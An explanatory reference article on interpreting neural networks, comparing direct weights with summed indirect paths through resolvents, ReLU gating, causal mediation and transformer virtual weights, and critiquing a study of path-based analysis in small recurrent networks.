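# Reading a neural network from its direct weights or from its indirect paths

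## Direct weights, indirect paths and how the two are computed

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units and the connections between them. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds the products and a constant called the unit's bias, usually applies a nonlinear function, and sends the result on. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs suit the task. After that the weights stay fixed, and anyone with the network's files can inspect them all.

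A weight measures how strongly one unit acts directly on another. In most networks, the first unit can also affect the second through indirect paths, by acting on a third unit that acts on the second. These paths can add to the direct effect, outweigh it or reverse it, so the weight alone does not measure the first unit's overall effect on the second. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore have to decide whether the weights are enough or whether they must count the indirect paths too. Neuroscientists face the same decision when they study the wiring of brains, and statisticians faced it about a century ago when they studied cause and effect.

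### A network of three units

A neural network can be represented as a weighted graph, with units as nodes and connections as weighted arrows. In a feedforward network, the arrows run from input units through hidden units to output units, so there are no loops. A recurrent network has loops because the values of the hidden units at one time step feed into the hidden units at the next. Each trip around a loop takes time, so a signal takes longer to travel along a longer path in a recurrent network.

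Even in a network of three units, one unit can have a positive direct weight to another and still lower it overall. Unit A acts on B with weight +1 and on C with weight +2, and C acts on B with weight −1. For now, there are no biases or nonlinear functions. If A increases by 1, the direct connection raises B by 1. C also increases by 2, which lowers B by 2, so B ends up 1 lower than before.

A path is a chain of connections from one unit to another. Its length is the number of connections, or hops, in it. Its strength is the product of their weights, because each connection multiplies the signal it carries by its weight. Here the direct effect of A on B is the strength of the one-hop path, +1. The indirect effect is the strength of the two-hop path through C, 2 × (−1) = −2. The total effect is their sum, −1.

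The vocabulary of direct and indirect effects is older than neural networks. Tanaka, Yagishita and Miyakawa (2011), in *Application of Mathematical Optimization Procedures to Intervention Effects in Structural Equation Models*, trace the linear models behind it to genetics in the 1920s and economics in the 1940s. One of their worked examples has six variables and eight paths from the first variable to the last. Only one path is direct, so the direct coefficient is one of the eight terms that sum to the total effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives a medical case in which the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. A birth-control pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself encourages thrombosis, so the pill has a harmful direct effect and a protective indirect one.

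### Why powers of the weight matrix sum paths

With three units one can list the paths by hand. For larger networks the bookkeeping goes into a matrix W, which for the example looks like this:

| from \ to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Each row of the matrix is a sending unit and each column is a receiving unit, as in Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory*. Others, including Zamora-López and Gilson (2023) in *An integrative dynamical perspective for graph theory*, put the receiver in the row. The two matrices are transposes of each other and contain the same information, but a reader who mixes them up will reverse the direction of every connection.

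Multiplying W by itself gives, for the entry from A to B,

(W²)_AB = W_AA·W_AB + W_AB·W_BB + W_AC·W_CB = 0 + 0 + 2·(−1) = −2.

Each term in this sum corresponds to one two-hop path from A to B, with A, B or C as the middle unit. The term is zero if either connection is missing. Multiplying W by itself therefore adds up the two-hop paths. Multiplying by W again extends each path by one hop, so W³ holds the sums over three-hop paths, and Wᵏ the sums over k-hop paths. A path may pass through the same unit more than once, so in graph theory it is called a walk.

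Zamora-López and Gilson give a physical picture of the same fact for networks in which every connection has weight 1. A ball starts on one node, and at each step every ball produces a new ball on each neighbouring node. In their graph of eight nodes, a single ball becomes two, then five, then eighteen. The number of balls on a given node after k steps is the number of k-hop paths that lead there. Listing paths one at a time soon becomes impractical in a large network, but computing how the balls spread takes one matrix multiplication per step. With real weights in place of ones, the count becomes a sum of path strengths, and positive and negative paths can offset each other.

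In the example, W³ is zero because no path has three hops. Every feedforward network has a maximum path length, so some power of W is always zero. *Identifying Total Causal Effects in Linear Models under Partial Homoscedasticity* (2024) gives the reason in matrix terms: without loops, one can reorder the variables to make the coefficient matrix triangular (here the order A, C, B works), and the linear system then has exactly one solution.

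### The resolvent, and when the series converges

Adding up all the powers of W gives the effect over paths of every length. The usual form includes a damping factor γ for each hop:

R = I + γW + (γW)² + (γW)³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹.

This matrix is called the resolvent. The identity matrix I represents paths of zero hops, from each unit to itself. Tanaka and colleagues leave that term out and write the total effects as (I − W)⁻¹W, which is the same sum starting at one hop. For the three units with γ = 1, the entry from A to B is 1 − 2 = −1, as expected.

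Loops make the series infinite. Suppose C also feeds itself with weight 0.5. A signal can now go from A to C and straight on to B, or circle through C any number of times first. The indirect paths have strengths −2, −1, −0.5 and so on, which sum to −4, so the total effect of A on B becomes −3. If the self-connection has weight 1.2 instead, the strengths are −2, −2.4, −2.88 and so on, and the sum diverges to minus infinity. The matrix I − W still has an inverse, but its entry from A to B is +11, which is not the sum of the path strengths. A computer will return this inverse without an error, so it can be read as a sum of paths only after checking that the series converges.

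Whether the series converges depends on the eigenvalues of W, the factors by which W stretches its own special directions. It converges when γ times the largest absolute value among them, the spectral radius, is below 1. Zamora-López and Gilson, and Sharma and colleagues, write the condition as γ < 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The two conditions are equivalent for networks without negative weights, but for networks with both signs the absolute value matters. For example, a self-connection of −1.2 on C gives the eigenvalues 0, 0 and −1.2. The largest is 0, but the series −2 + 2.4 − 2.88 + … diverges. In a feedforward network all eigenvalues are zero, and the series has finitely many nonzero terms, so it converges for any γ.

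Damping ensures convergence, but the amount by which it discounts longer paths can change the sign of the computed influence. In the original three-unit network, the resolvent's entry from A to B is γ − 2γ², which is −0.48 at γ = 0.8 and +0.08 at γ = 0.4. The sign changes because damping multiplies the two-hop path by γ twice and the direct connection only once. Communicability, another common measure, divides the k-th power of W by k! instead of multiplying it by γᵏ, and gives an influence of 1 − 2/2 = 0 on the same network.

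The right discount depends on how signals travel through the network. Zamora-López and Gilson's main point is that each such measure assumes a model of propagation, whether or not its users say so. The resolvent assumes a leaky network, in which every unit continually loses part of its activity. Under constant input, activity in such a network settles at a level proportional to the one the resolvent gives, and γ corresponds to the time constant of the leak. Communicability assumes a network without a leak, observed at one moment. An ordinary linear feedforward network has no discount, so γ = 1 is exact there.

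The calculation needs one more adjustment for a recurrent network that runs for a limited time. Sharma and colleagues trained networks on sequences of L time steps. A signal takes one hop to enter, at most L − 1 hops among the hidden units, and one hop to leave, so no path longer than L + 1 hops can affect the final output. They therefore cut the series off at L + 1 hops.

### Units that switch on and off

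So far every path has always been open. But most networks contain nonlinear units. The simplest common kind is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative values into zero. If C is a ReLU unit with bias −3 and B stays linear, then C = ReLU(2A − 3) and B = A − C.

| | A = 1 | A = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to C (2A − 3) | −1 | 7 |
| Value of C | 0 | 7 |
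| Value of B | 1 | −2 |
| Slope of B with respect to A | +1 | −1 |

The weights are the same in both columns, but the indirect path becomes active at A = 1.5. At A = 1 the path is inactive, and the direct weight fully accounts for what B does. At A = 5 the indirect path outweighs the direct connection.

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula. The output of a feedforward ReLU network is a sum over paths. Each path contributes its strength times its input if all the units on it are active, and zero otherwise. Biases start their own paths. In the example, B = A + φ·(−2A + 3), where φ is 1 when C is active and 0 otherwise. The +3 is C's bias, −3, multiplied by the weight from C to B, −1. At A = 5, C is active, so B = 5 − 10 + 3 = −2.

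As long as the set of active units stays the same, such a network is linear. The Jacobian is the matrix of its slopes, one for each output with respect to each input. *LipBaB* (2021), a paper on computing how steeply a ReLU network can respond to its input, notes that the Jacobian is constant throughout a region with one pattern of active units and undefined where the input to some unit is exactly zero. In the example, that happens at A = 1.5, where the slope jumps from +1 to −1.

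The Jacobian and the resolvent fail in different ways. The resolvent with γ = 1 gives −1 for A's effect on B whatever the input, which is correct at A = 5 and wrong at A = 1. The Jacobian is exact at both, but only for small changes around each. Extending the slope of +1 at A = 1 to A = 5 would give a prediction of 5 for B, when the actual value is −2. The Jacobian also has to be computed at a particular input, and there are always inputs nobody has tried. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues defend the resolvent as a measure of the routes a network could use, rather than those it does use on a given occasion. They also have brains in mind, where measuring the response to every natural stimulus is impossible. Their defense is reasonable as long as one remembers that a possible route may be inactive for a given input.

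### Direct and indirect effects in nonlinear networks

In a linear network, the direct effect is the weight, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Pearl shows that neither holds in general. For example, suppose B is also a ReLU unit, with B = ReLU(A − C), and A increases from 1 to 5. B then falls from 1 to 0, so the total effect is −1.

The direct effect is the change in B when A changes and C is held fixed. If C stays at 0, its value when A was 1, B rises from 1 to 5 and the direct effect is +4. If C stays at 7, B is zero before and after, so the direct effect is 0. The weight from A to B is +1 in both cases, but its effect depends on the state of B, which depends on C. Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect when the experimenter chooses the value of C. The natural direct effect is computed with C at the value it had before A changed, so here it is +4.

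An indirect effect is harder to isolate, because holding units fixed cannot block the direct connection. Pearl's solution is to keep A at its old value and set C to the value it would have taken under A's new value. With A at 1 and C at 7, B falls from 1 to 0, an indirect effect of −1. The direct and indirect effects now sum to +3, but the total effect is −1. The total effect instead equals the indirect effect of the change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Going back from A = 5 to A = 1 with C held at 7 leaves B at 0, so the total is −1 − 0 = −1. In a linear system, the direct effect of the reverse change has the same size and the opposite sign, so the total equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

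Interpretability researchers applied these definitions with parts of the network as C. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) studied gender bias in language models by measuring how much of the effect of a text edit passes through a particular neuron or attention head. A simpler version is now common. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines the indirect effect as the output of a normal run minus the output of a run in which the researcher sets the intermediate part to some other value. Setting it to zero is the simplest form of ablation. In the network with a linear B, ablating C at A = 5 moves B from −2 to 5, an indirect effect of −7, but at A = 1 the same ablation changes nothing. Researchers also use the value from a contrasting input or the average over many inputs, and the three choices can give different indirect effects.

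### What speaks for reading the weights

Direct weights are still worth examining. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as the machine instructions. They are surprised that researchers so seldom look at the weights. A map of a brain's wiring shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or whether a connection excites or inhibits. In an artificial network, the weights provide both.

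Weights are also the same for every input. The weight from A to B is +1 whatever the value of A, whereas unit values, the Jacobian and ablation results describe a network at the inputs somebody chose to test. A weight is exact too, with no sampling error and no dependence on a choice of baseline. Together with the wiring and the activation functions, the full set of weights and biases determines everything the network will compute, but a single weight, or a list of the largest hundred, does not.

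ResNet18, a fairly small image classifier, has about eleven million weights. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) reports that it has on the order of 10⁵³ paths. No one can inspect that many paths individually, but they can be summed without being listed. If all the paths are open, matrix multiplication gives the sum. If only some are open, a single backward pass gives the sum over the paths through the units active at one input, and this sum has to be recomputed whenever the pattern of active units changes.

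Sometimes the direct effect is what one wants to know. Pearl argues that this is true of the pill, because its direct effect on the blood is a stable biological relationship, while its total effect varies with marital status and anything else that affects a woman's chance of becoming pregnant. The direct effect therefore applies across populations. Likewise, removing or retraining C in the example changes the total effect of A on B but leaves the direct weight at +1.

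### What speaks against it

The basic objection is that the effects of many weak paths add up. If a hundred units take the place of C, each with a weight of 0.1 from A and −0.2 to B, then each path has a strength of −0.02. Together they total −2, which is twice the size of the direct connection and opposite in sign. None of these units' weights would appear on a list of strong connections. Voss and colleagues generally studied the largest weights. They acknowledge a long tail of small ones and say they do not know how much those contribute.

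The effects of different paths can also cancel, so their sum can hide an input that the network uses. Lim and colleagues give a small network with two inputs in which the second input reaches the output through two hidden units, with strength +1 on one path and −1 on the other. When both units are active, the second input disappears from the summed formula. The total is correct, since small changes in that input don't change the output. But the network still uses the input on both paths, and the input affects the output again when one of the two units switches off. An analyst who looked only at the total would miss this, as would one who used expanded weights, which are the products of adjacent layers' weights with the nonlinear steps ignored.

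Another objection is that a single weight can change size without changing the function the network computes. In the earlier example, C = ReLU(2A − 3) and B = A − C. If we multiply C's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, C becomes ReLU(20A − 30), ten times its former value, and B becomes A − 0.1·C, which gives the same result as before for every input. At A = 1, C is still 0 and B is still 1. At A = 5, C rises from 7 to 70, but B is still 5 − 7 = −2. The weights have changed from 2 and −1 to 20 and −0.1, but their product is still −2.

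Before the change, the connection from C to B was as strong as the one from A to B. Now it looks ten times weaker. Someone who deleted all weights with magnitude below 0.5 would remove it, and B would be 5 instead of −2 at A = 5. The same rule would have deleted nothing from the original network.

Multiplying a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor, leaves the network's function unchanged. Each unit can have its own factor, so infinitely many networks with different weights behave identically. The products of the weights along paths from input to output are the same in all of them, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes training methods that use these products for that reason. Ordinary gradient descent, however, can train equivalent networks differently depending on their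 initial weights. Lebeurrier and colleagues used this to speed up training. By rescaling a network at the start without changing its function, they reached the same accuracy on a standard image task in two-thirds of the usual number of epochs.

The rescaling argument is strong against comparing the raw sizes of weights, but it has limits. Rescaling never changes the sign of a weight, because the factor must be positive, and it doesn't affect a direct connection from an input to an output, because neither end is a hidden unit. One can also fix the scale by convention before comparing, for instance by choosing the network in the family with the smallest overall weights, as some of the earlier methods that Lebeurrier and colleagues review do. Another remedy is to multiply the weight by the value of the unit that sends the signal, though the product then depends on the input as well as the weights.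 At A = 5, C contributes −1 × 7 = −7 to B in one network and −0.1 × 70 = −7 in the other.

### The parts of a transformer

Language models use a design called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard description of its wiring for this kind of analysis. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum kept at each token position. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. At the end, a last matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. Since layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer adds remains available to all later ones unless a layer in between adds its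 negative.

A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head transforms the stream at earlier tokens with fixed matrices and adds the result at the current token. How much it takes from each token depends on the text, similar to how the input switches a ReLU on or off. The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network with one hidden layer of neurons that works on each position separately.

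Because the stream is a plain sum, one can calculate how strongly any component acts through it on any later one by multiplying the earlier component's write matrix by the later one's read matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the product virtual weights. (They multiply column vectors from the left, so their formulas put the earlier component on the right.) For example, if the stream has two dimensions, one neuron writes the vector (1, 2), and a neuron ten layers later reads with (3, −1), the virtual weight between them is 1·3 + 2·(−1) = 1. This number is as fixed and as exactly known as the model's stored weights, though it is not stored itself. Layer normalization rescales the stream before each reading by a factor that depends on the input, so virtual weights hold only up to that factor.

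Single neurons and single dimensions of the stream are often poor units of analysis, so interpretability researchers prefer to speak of features, which are directions or learned units that each stand for one recognisable thing, such as a language or a place name. A model appears to have many more features than dimensions, and it stores them in superposition, with overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the pressure to share dimensions by noting that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have therefore already written to the stream. In two dimensions, three features can at best point 120 degrees apart, so whatever reads one of them at full strength also picks up each of the others at −0.5. Such overlaps produce interference weights, which are virtual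 weights that either do nothing for the model's behaviour or harm it.

To find features, researchers train a second, more interpretable network alongside the model. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It learns to produce the same output from the same input using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Transcoder features read from and write to the residual stream with fixed vectors, so they have virtual weights between them, as neurons do. These weights are exact for the substitute, but they describe the original model only as well as the substitute imitates it.

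### What counts as one hop

A virtual weight between two features counts as a direct weight if the features are the nodes of the graph. If the dimensions of the residual stream are nodes too, the same connection is a sum of two-hop paths, one through each dimension. In the linear version of the three-unit network, if we leave out C and keep only A and B, the one remaining arrow has a weight of −1, so the direct weight changes sign even though the network hasn't changed. Pearl defines a direct effect as one that no other variable in the model mediates, so whether an effect is direct depends on which variables we choose to include.

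Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the residual stream, along with all the matrices that write to it or read from it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation changes each weight into or out of a single dimension but leaves every virtual weight unchanged. This is a stronger form of the rescaling argument, since a rotation can also flip signs, and it counts against treating the dimensions of the stream as nodes.

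Mueller and colleagues describe a trade-off among the remaining candidates for nodes. Neurons, attention heads and whole layers are parts of the model itself, so a researcher can examine them one by one without further tools. But the concepts a person would recognise often correspond to directions spread across many neurons, and finding those directions requires training an additional component that introduces its own errors. Sharma and colleagues avoid the difficulty by studying small recurrent networks, whose units are the obvious nodes, and leave open what a node and an edge should be in a transformer. Path lengths from different studies therefore can't be compared directly. A single hop is one time step in a recurrent network but may span twenty layers in a language model.

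## A small recurrent network trained on modular tasks

Sharma and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks for which one can work out in advance how strongly each input should affect each output, which makes the networks a convenient test case. They compared this optimal map with two readings of the trained networks, one from the hidden weights and one from summed paths. The summed paths matched the map closely, while the hidden weights barely matched it. The finding is sound, but much of it follows from algebra and from which weights they chose to compare.

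### Four tasks with known answers

Each network has 16 inputs, divided into four modules of four. At each of five time steps, the inputs of a module deliver four noisy readings of one number, the module's mean. After the fifth step the network has to output four target numbers, each repeated on four outputs. An example without the noise shows how the tasks differ:

| Task | Module means | Targets |
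|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 2, 3, −1, 4 | 2, 3, −1, 4 |
| Subtraction | 2, 5, 4, 8 | 2, 3, −1, 4 |
| Addition | 2, 3, −1, 4 | 2, 5, 4, 8 |
| Multiplication | 2, 3, −1, 4 | 2, 6, −6, −24 |

In the subtraction task, the module means are running totals, and the network has to subtract the previous total from each one. In the addition task, it has to produce the running totals.

In the averaging task, the network gets 20 readings of each mean, from four inputs over five steps. If the noise has variance σ_ε² and the means vary around zero with variance σ_μ², the best estimate of a mean is the sum of its 20 readings divided by 20 + σ_ε²/σ_μ². This estimate gives equal weight to all 20 readings and zero weight to readings from other modules. The optimal map, written as a 16 × 16 matrix of inputs against outputs, has four equal blocks along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The map for subtraction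 also has negative blocks between adjacent modules, and the map for addition has positive blocks from earlier modules to later ones. Multiplication is not linear, so Sharma and colleagues used the expected slopes of the targets with respect to the module means.

### Summed paths against hidden weights

Each task has ten networks, trained from different random starting weights. Every network has one layer of 16 hidden units and three weight matrices: W_ih from inputs to hidden units, W_hh among the hidden units, and W_ho from hidden units to outputs. Training ran for 100 passes through the data and, except in the multiplication task, included a small penalty on the hidden weights. Training ten networks took about 15 seconds on a laptop.

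To sum the paths, Sharma and colleagues treated each network as a graph of 48 nodes. Paths from an input to an output have at least two hops, and with five time steps the cutoff is six:

R_io = Σ γᵏ · W_ih · W_hh^(k−2) · W_ho, for k = 2 to 6, with γ = α/λ_max and α = 0.8.

Each entry of R_io is the summed influence of one input on one output. The table gives the average correlations with the optimal map.

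| Task | Summed paths (R_io) | Hidden weights (W_hh) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.989 | 0.238 |
| Subtraction | 0.990 | 0.194 |
| Addition | 0.935 | 0.098 |
| Multiplication | 0.921 | 0.031 |

No input connects directly to an output in these networks, so the direct input–output weights are all zero and can't be used for a correlation. Sharma and colleagues used W_hh instead. It is also 16 × 16, and with as many hidden units as inputs, a network could reserve four hidden units for each module and connect only units within the same group. W_hh would then have the same blocks as the map for averaging, but the researchers found no such blocks.

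### Hidden units have no fixed order

Criticisms without a named source, here and below, are this reference's own analysis. The first is that W_hh's correlation with the map depends on the order of the hidden units, which is arbitrary. Swapping two units together with all their connections leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, a symmetry that *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) attributes to work from 1990. R_io also stays the same, because every path keeps its strength, but the swap moves entries around in W_hh and so changes its correlation with the map.

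The trained networks' W_hh had a correlation of only 0.238 with the map for averaging, but this is no evidence that the hidden weights lack modules, because the correlation depends on the order of the hidden units. Perfectly modular hidden weights, with 1 between units of the same group and 0 elsewhere, would correlate perfectly with the map if the hidden units were in the same order as the inputs. In a random order, the correlation would average 0.20, because the 16 self-connections always stay on the diagonal but two different units from one group end up in the same block with a probability of only 3 in 15. A matrix with equal self-connections and no other weights would have a correlation of 0.45 in any order.

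Visual inspection has the same problem. Sharma and colleagues show the mean hidden matrix of the ten networks, but the third hidden unit of one network has no particular relation to the third hidden unit of another. Averaging would therefore blur the blocks even if every network had them. Sorting the hidden units before comparing them, for instance by the module that feeds them most strongly, would be one remedy.

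*Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) provides separate evidence that hidden weights are hard to interpret one by one. Dräger rotated the hidden matrices of trained networks into a triangular form, which separates the eigenvalues from the couplings between the network's modes (its patterns of joint activity). In a 72-unit network that had learned to repeat a sequence, zeroing the couplings among the weaker modes left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing those from weaker to leading modes cut it to about 64%. In networks trained to generate sine waves, zeroing the couplings among the weaker modes raised the error from below 0.01 to about 2, on a scale where always predicting the mean gives 1. So whether a block of weights is dispensable can depend on the network. Dräger cautions that a dispensable block may simply lie outside the few directions of activity that a task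 uses.

The two-hop product W_ih·W_ho would have been a fairer baseline for Sharma and colleagues. It runs from inputs to outputs, as the optimal map does, and relabelling the hidden units doesn't affect it. It covers only the last time step, but in the averaging task the optimal map is the same at every step, so the product should already have the four blocks. The reported correlations show that one has to multiply weight matrices together, since even the two-hop product sums over 16 paths for each input and output, but they don't show that paths longer than two hops add anything.

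### Why the summed paths had to match

*How Temporal Correlations Shape Memory in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fokam, Akpevwoghene and Dawson, 2026) expresses the output of a linear recurrent network as a weighted sum of its inputs. In the notation used here, the weights on the input at step t are the entries of W_ih·W_hh^(L−t)·W_ho, where L is the number of steps. Each entry is a sum of path strengths, so in a linear network the path sums are the input–output map.

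Three of the four tasks are linear. Because every reading contains independent noise, each of these tasks has exactly one best linear map, and a linear network with close to the lowest possible error must have path sums close to that map. Correlations of 0.99 therefore confirm that the networks learned the task, but they are weaker evidence for the resolvent as a method of discovery, because the correlations would almost certainly be high in any linear network that had learned the task.

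The result would mean more if the hidden units were nonlinear, but the paper doesn't name their activation function. Sharma and colleagues used PyTorch, where recurrent layers default to tanh, a function that passes small signals on almost unchanged and flattens large ones. If they used tanh, the high correlations suggest that the units stayed mostly in their nearly linear range while the networks solved the linear tasks. A network that relied on saturated units could give a much poorer match.

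Multiplication needs nonlinear units, but its optimal map doesn't show this. The slope of μ₁μ₂ with respect to μ₁ is μ₂, which varies across sequences and averages zero. The products' other slopes also average zero. Only the slope of the first target, μ₁, with respect to itself remains, so the map has a single block of 16 nonzero entries out of 256.

A network that estimated the first mean and gave zero for every product would match this map perfectly. The best linear network does this, because products of independent zero-mean numbers have no linear correlation with the numbers themselves. The correlation of 0.921 therefore shows that the path sums found the one linear part of the task. It doesn't show how the networks multiply, which no fixed matrix could describe, because a fixed matrix has only one slope for each pair of input and output.

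### Reading time from path length

The hop-by-hop analysis is the more informative part of the study. Each connection among the hidden units takes one time step, so a path's length determines which input it carries. For example, an input at step 3 of 5 reaches the hidden units on its first hop, moves to step 4 on its second and step 5 on its third, and reaches the output on its fourth. In general, an input at step t of L needs one hop to enter, L − t hops to reach the last step and one hop to leave, for a total of k = L − t + 2 hops. A path of k hops therefore carries the input from k − 2 steps before the last step.

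Sharma and colleagues tested this with an on–off version of the averaging task, where the inputs are readings at steps 1, 3 and 5 and pure noise at steps 2 and 4.

| Hops (k) | Hops among hidden units | Input carried | Content in the on–off task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | step 5 | signal |
| 3 | 1 | step 4 | noise |
| 4 | 2 | step 3 | signal |
| 5 | 3 | step 2 | noise |
| 6 | 4 | step 1 | signal |

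A network that averages the signal and ignores the noise should have modular path sums when k is even but not when k is odd. The trained networks largely matched this prediction. The four blocks appeared at two, four and six hops, while only a faint block pattern appeared at three and five. Sharma and colleagues attribute the faint pattern to even and odd paths sharing the same hidden weights, so structure that serves the signal can also appear in the odd paths.

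In a network with two hidden units, P and Q, the same weights can treat alternate steps differently. The input feeds only P, the output reads only P, and P and Q each act on the other with weight 1. A signal arrives in P, moves to Q at the next step and returns to P at the step after that. The two-, four- and six-hop paths therefore have strength 1, and no three- or five-hop path exists. The direct weights are the same at every step, so one can see the alternation only by multiplying the hidden matrix by itself. The two-hop product W_ih·W_ho doesn't show it either. This makes the on–off task better evidence for counting longer paths than the correlations in the four main tasks.

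A path can be weak even when the task uses the corresponding input. Fokam and colleagues simulated training in a simplified network with an input weight a, a hidden self-connection b and an output weight c, so that an input from n steps back affects the output through a single path of strength a·bⁿ·c. The target's correlation with the inputs was multiplied by 0.6 for each step back. When the inputs were independent, b settled at 0.6. When neighbouring inputs had a correlation of 0.3, b settled at 0.41, and when the correlation was 0.6, b returned to zero, leaving only the two-hop path.

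Correlated inputs partly repeat one another, so the latest input already supplies what the network would otherwise have to retain, and training leaves the longer paths weak. At a correlation of 0.9, b settled at −0.5. Successive inputs then act with opposite signs, and the network responds more to changes in the input than to its level. Interpreting path strengths as a description of the task therefore also requires knowing the statistics of the inputs.

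### How much a longer path should count

R_io multiplies each path's strength by γ once per hop. If λ_max is 1, γ is 0.8, and a six-hop path counts 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 times as much as a two-hop path of equal strength. This discount does not matter for the averaging task, because the task's optimal map is the same at every step and a correlation does not depend on overall scale.

The discount can be misleading for other tasks. Suppose a network outputs the last input minus the one before, through a two-hop path of strength +1 and a three-hop path of strength −1. The undiscounted sum is 0, which is correct for a constant input. The discounted sum is 0.64 − 0.512 = 0.128, which wrongly indicates a positive influence. Only the separate terms show that the network detects changes. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in the on–off task by examining the undiscounted powers of W one at a time.

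They list the discount as a limitation of their method, since the resolvent assumes a leaky cascade, and suggest that communicability may suit other systems better. Communicability divides the contribution of walks of length k by k!, which is one choice among several. In *The Physics of Communicability in Complex Networks* (2011), the weights on walks of different lengths only have to make the series converge, favour short walks and give positive values.

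For a recurrent network of this kind, the factorial fits worse than the resolvent. A six-hop path would count 2!/6! = 1/360 as much as a two-hop path, so the first of five inputs would add almost nothing to the sum. *Dynamic communicability and epidemic spread* (2016), which applies both measures to contact networks that change over time, notes that discounting this severe may make nodes impossible to tell apart. It proposes a tunable factor, βᵏ/k!, that can give longer walks more weight.

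Of the propagation models that Zamora-López and Gilson describe, only the discrete cascade (the multiplying balls) matches a linear recurrent network, and it has no discount. The sum here doesn't need a discount to converge either, because it stops at six hops and so is always finite. Setting γ = 1 would have given the exact total for a linear network without assuming anything about leaks.

### Penalising paths instead of weights

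Sharma and colleagues also used path sums to train networks. L1 regularisation, a common way to keep a network simple, adds β·Σ|W| to the training error, where β sets the penalty's strength. But a few weights can still make many paths. If all 16 inputs feed one hidden unit and that unit feeds all 16 outputs, 32 nonzero weights out of the network's 768 connect all 256 input-output pairs. Their alternative, the resolvent-RNN or R-RNN, replaces the penalty with β·Σ|R_io|. They compute R_io from W without dividing by λ_max, because otherwise a network could lower the penalty just by increasing its largest eigenvalue.

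For each penalty, they trained ten networks at each of ten values of β from 0.0001 to 0.01, on the averaging and on–off tasks. On both tasks, the best R-RNN had a lower test error than the best L1 network. The R-RNNs had larger weights than the L1 networks but much smaller path sums. As β increased, the L1 networks quickly got worse, while the R-RNNs lost little accuracy.

The best L1 networks had β = 0.0001, the lowest value tested, whereas the best R-RNNs had β = 0.0023. A weaker L1 penalty, or none, might have done better, so the experiment doesn't establish that penalising paths works better than a well-tuned L1 penalty. The same β also doesn't mean the same strength of penalty, since the L1 penalty adds up 768 weights and the R-RNN penalty adds up 256 path sums. This difference in scale may partly explain why R-RNNs were more robust at high β.

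The penalty also sums over paths before taking the absolute value, so paths of opposite sign can cancel. It is 0.128 for the change-detecting network above, but 0.64 + 0.512 = 1.152 for a network with two positive paths of the same strengths. The penalty can therefore be small because paths offset each other rather than because training removed them.

The penalty makes this easier because it sums over paths of one to ten hops. No one-hop path exists, and paths of seven or more hops can't deliver any input within five steps, but those longer paths can still offset active ones in the sum. In the averaging task, however, the best R-RNN had lower total path strength than the best L1 network at every hop length, so cancellation between different lengths can't be the whole explanation.

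In the on–off task, the R-RNN mainly weakened the paths of two, four and six hops, which carry the signal, and left the others relatively unchanged. Sharma and colleagues regard this as sparsity that matches the task. A penalty on unnecessary routes might be expected to weaken the noise-carrying paths instead, but those may already have been too weak to reduce much further.

In the earlier paper *Path-Normalized Optimization of Recurrent Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Neyshabur, Wu and colleagues (2016) multiply the squared weights along each path and add up the products, so paths of opposite sign cannot cancel. Two paths with strengths +3 and −3 give 9 + 9 = 18, whereas the absolute value of their sum is 0. They used this measure to choose the size of training steps rather than as a penalty, and doing so made plain ReLU networks easier to train on tasks with long-term dependencies.

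Their work also extends the rescaling argument to recurrent ReLU networks. Rescaling each hidden unit by its own positive factor α multiplies the weight from unit k to unit j by αⱼ/αₖ, which changes an L1 penalty but not the path strengths from input to output. *Path-SGD* (2015), which introduced the method for feedforward networks, shows that such a path measure equals the minimum of a certain measure of weight size over all rescaled versions of a network. R-RNN has the same advantage, since rescaling alone can't lower its penalty.

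The spatially embedded networks of *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links* (2023) are closer to R-RNN. They give each hidden unit a position in three-dimensional space and limit communication between units. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024) gives the penalty as Σ|W ⊙ D ⊙ C|, where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, D holds the distances between units and C their communicability. The penalty on a weight is therefore larger if its two units are far apart or if many paths already connect them. R-RNN penalises only the total effect of inputs on outputs and does not constrain how that effect is spread across the hidden weights.

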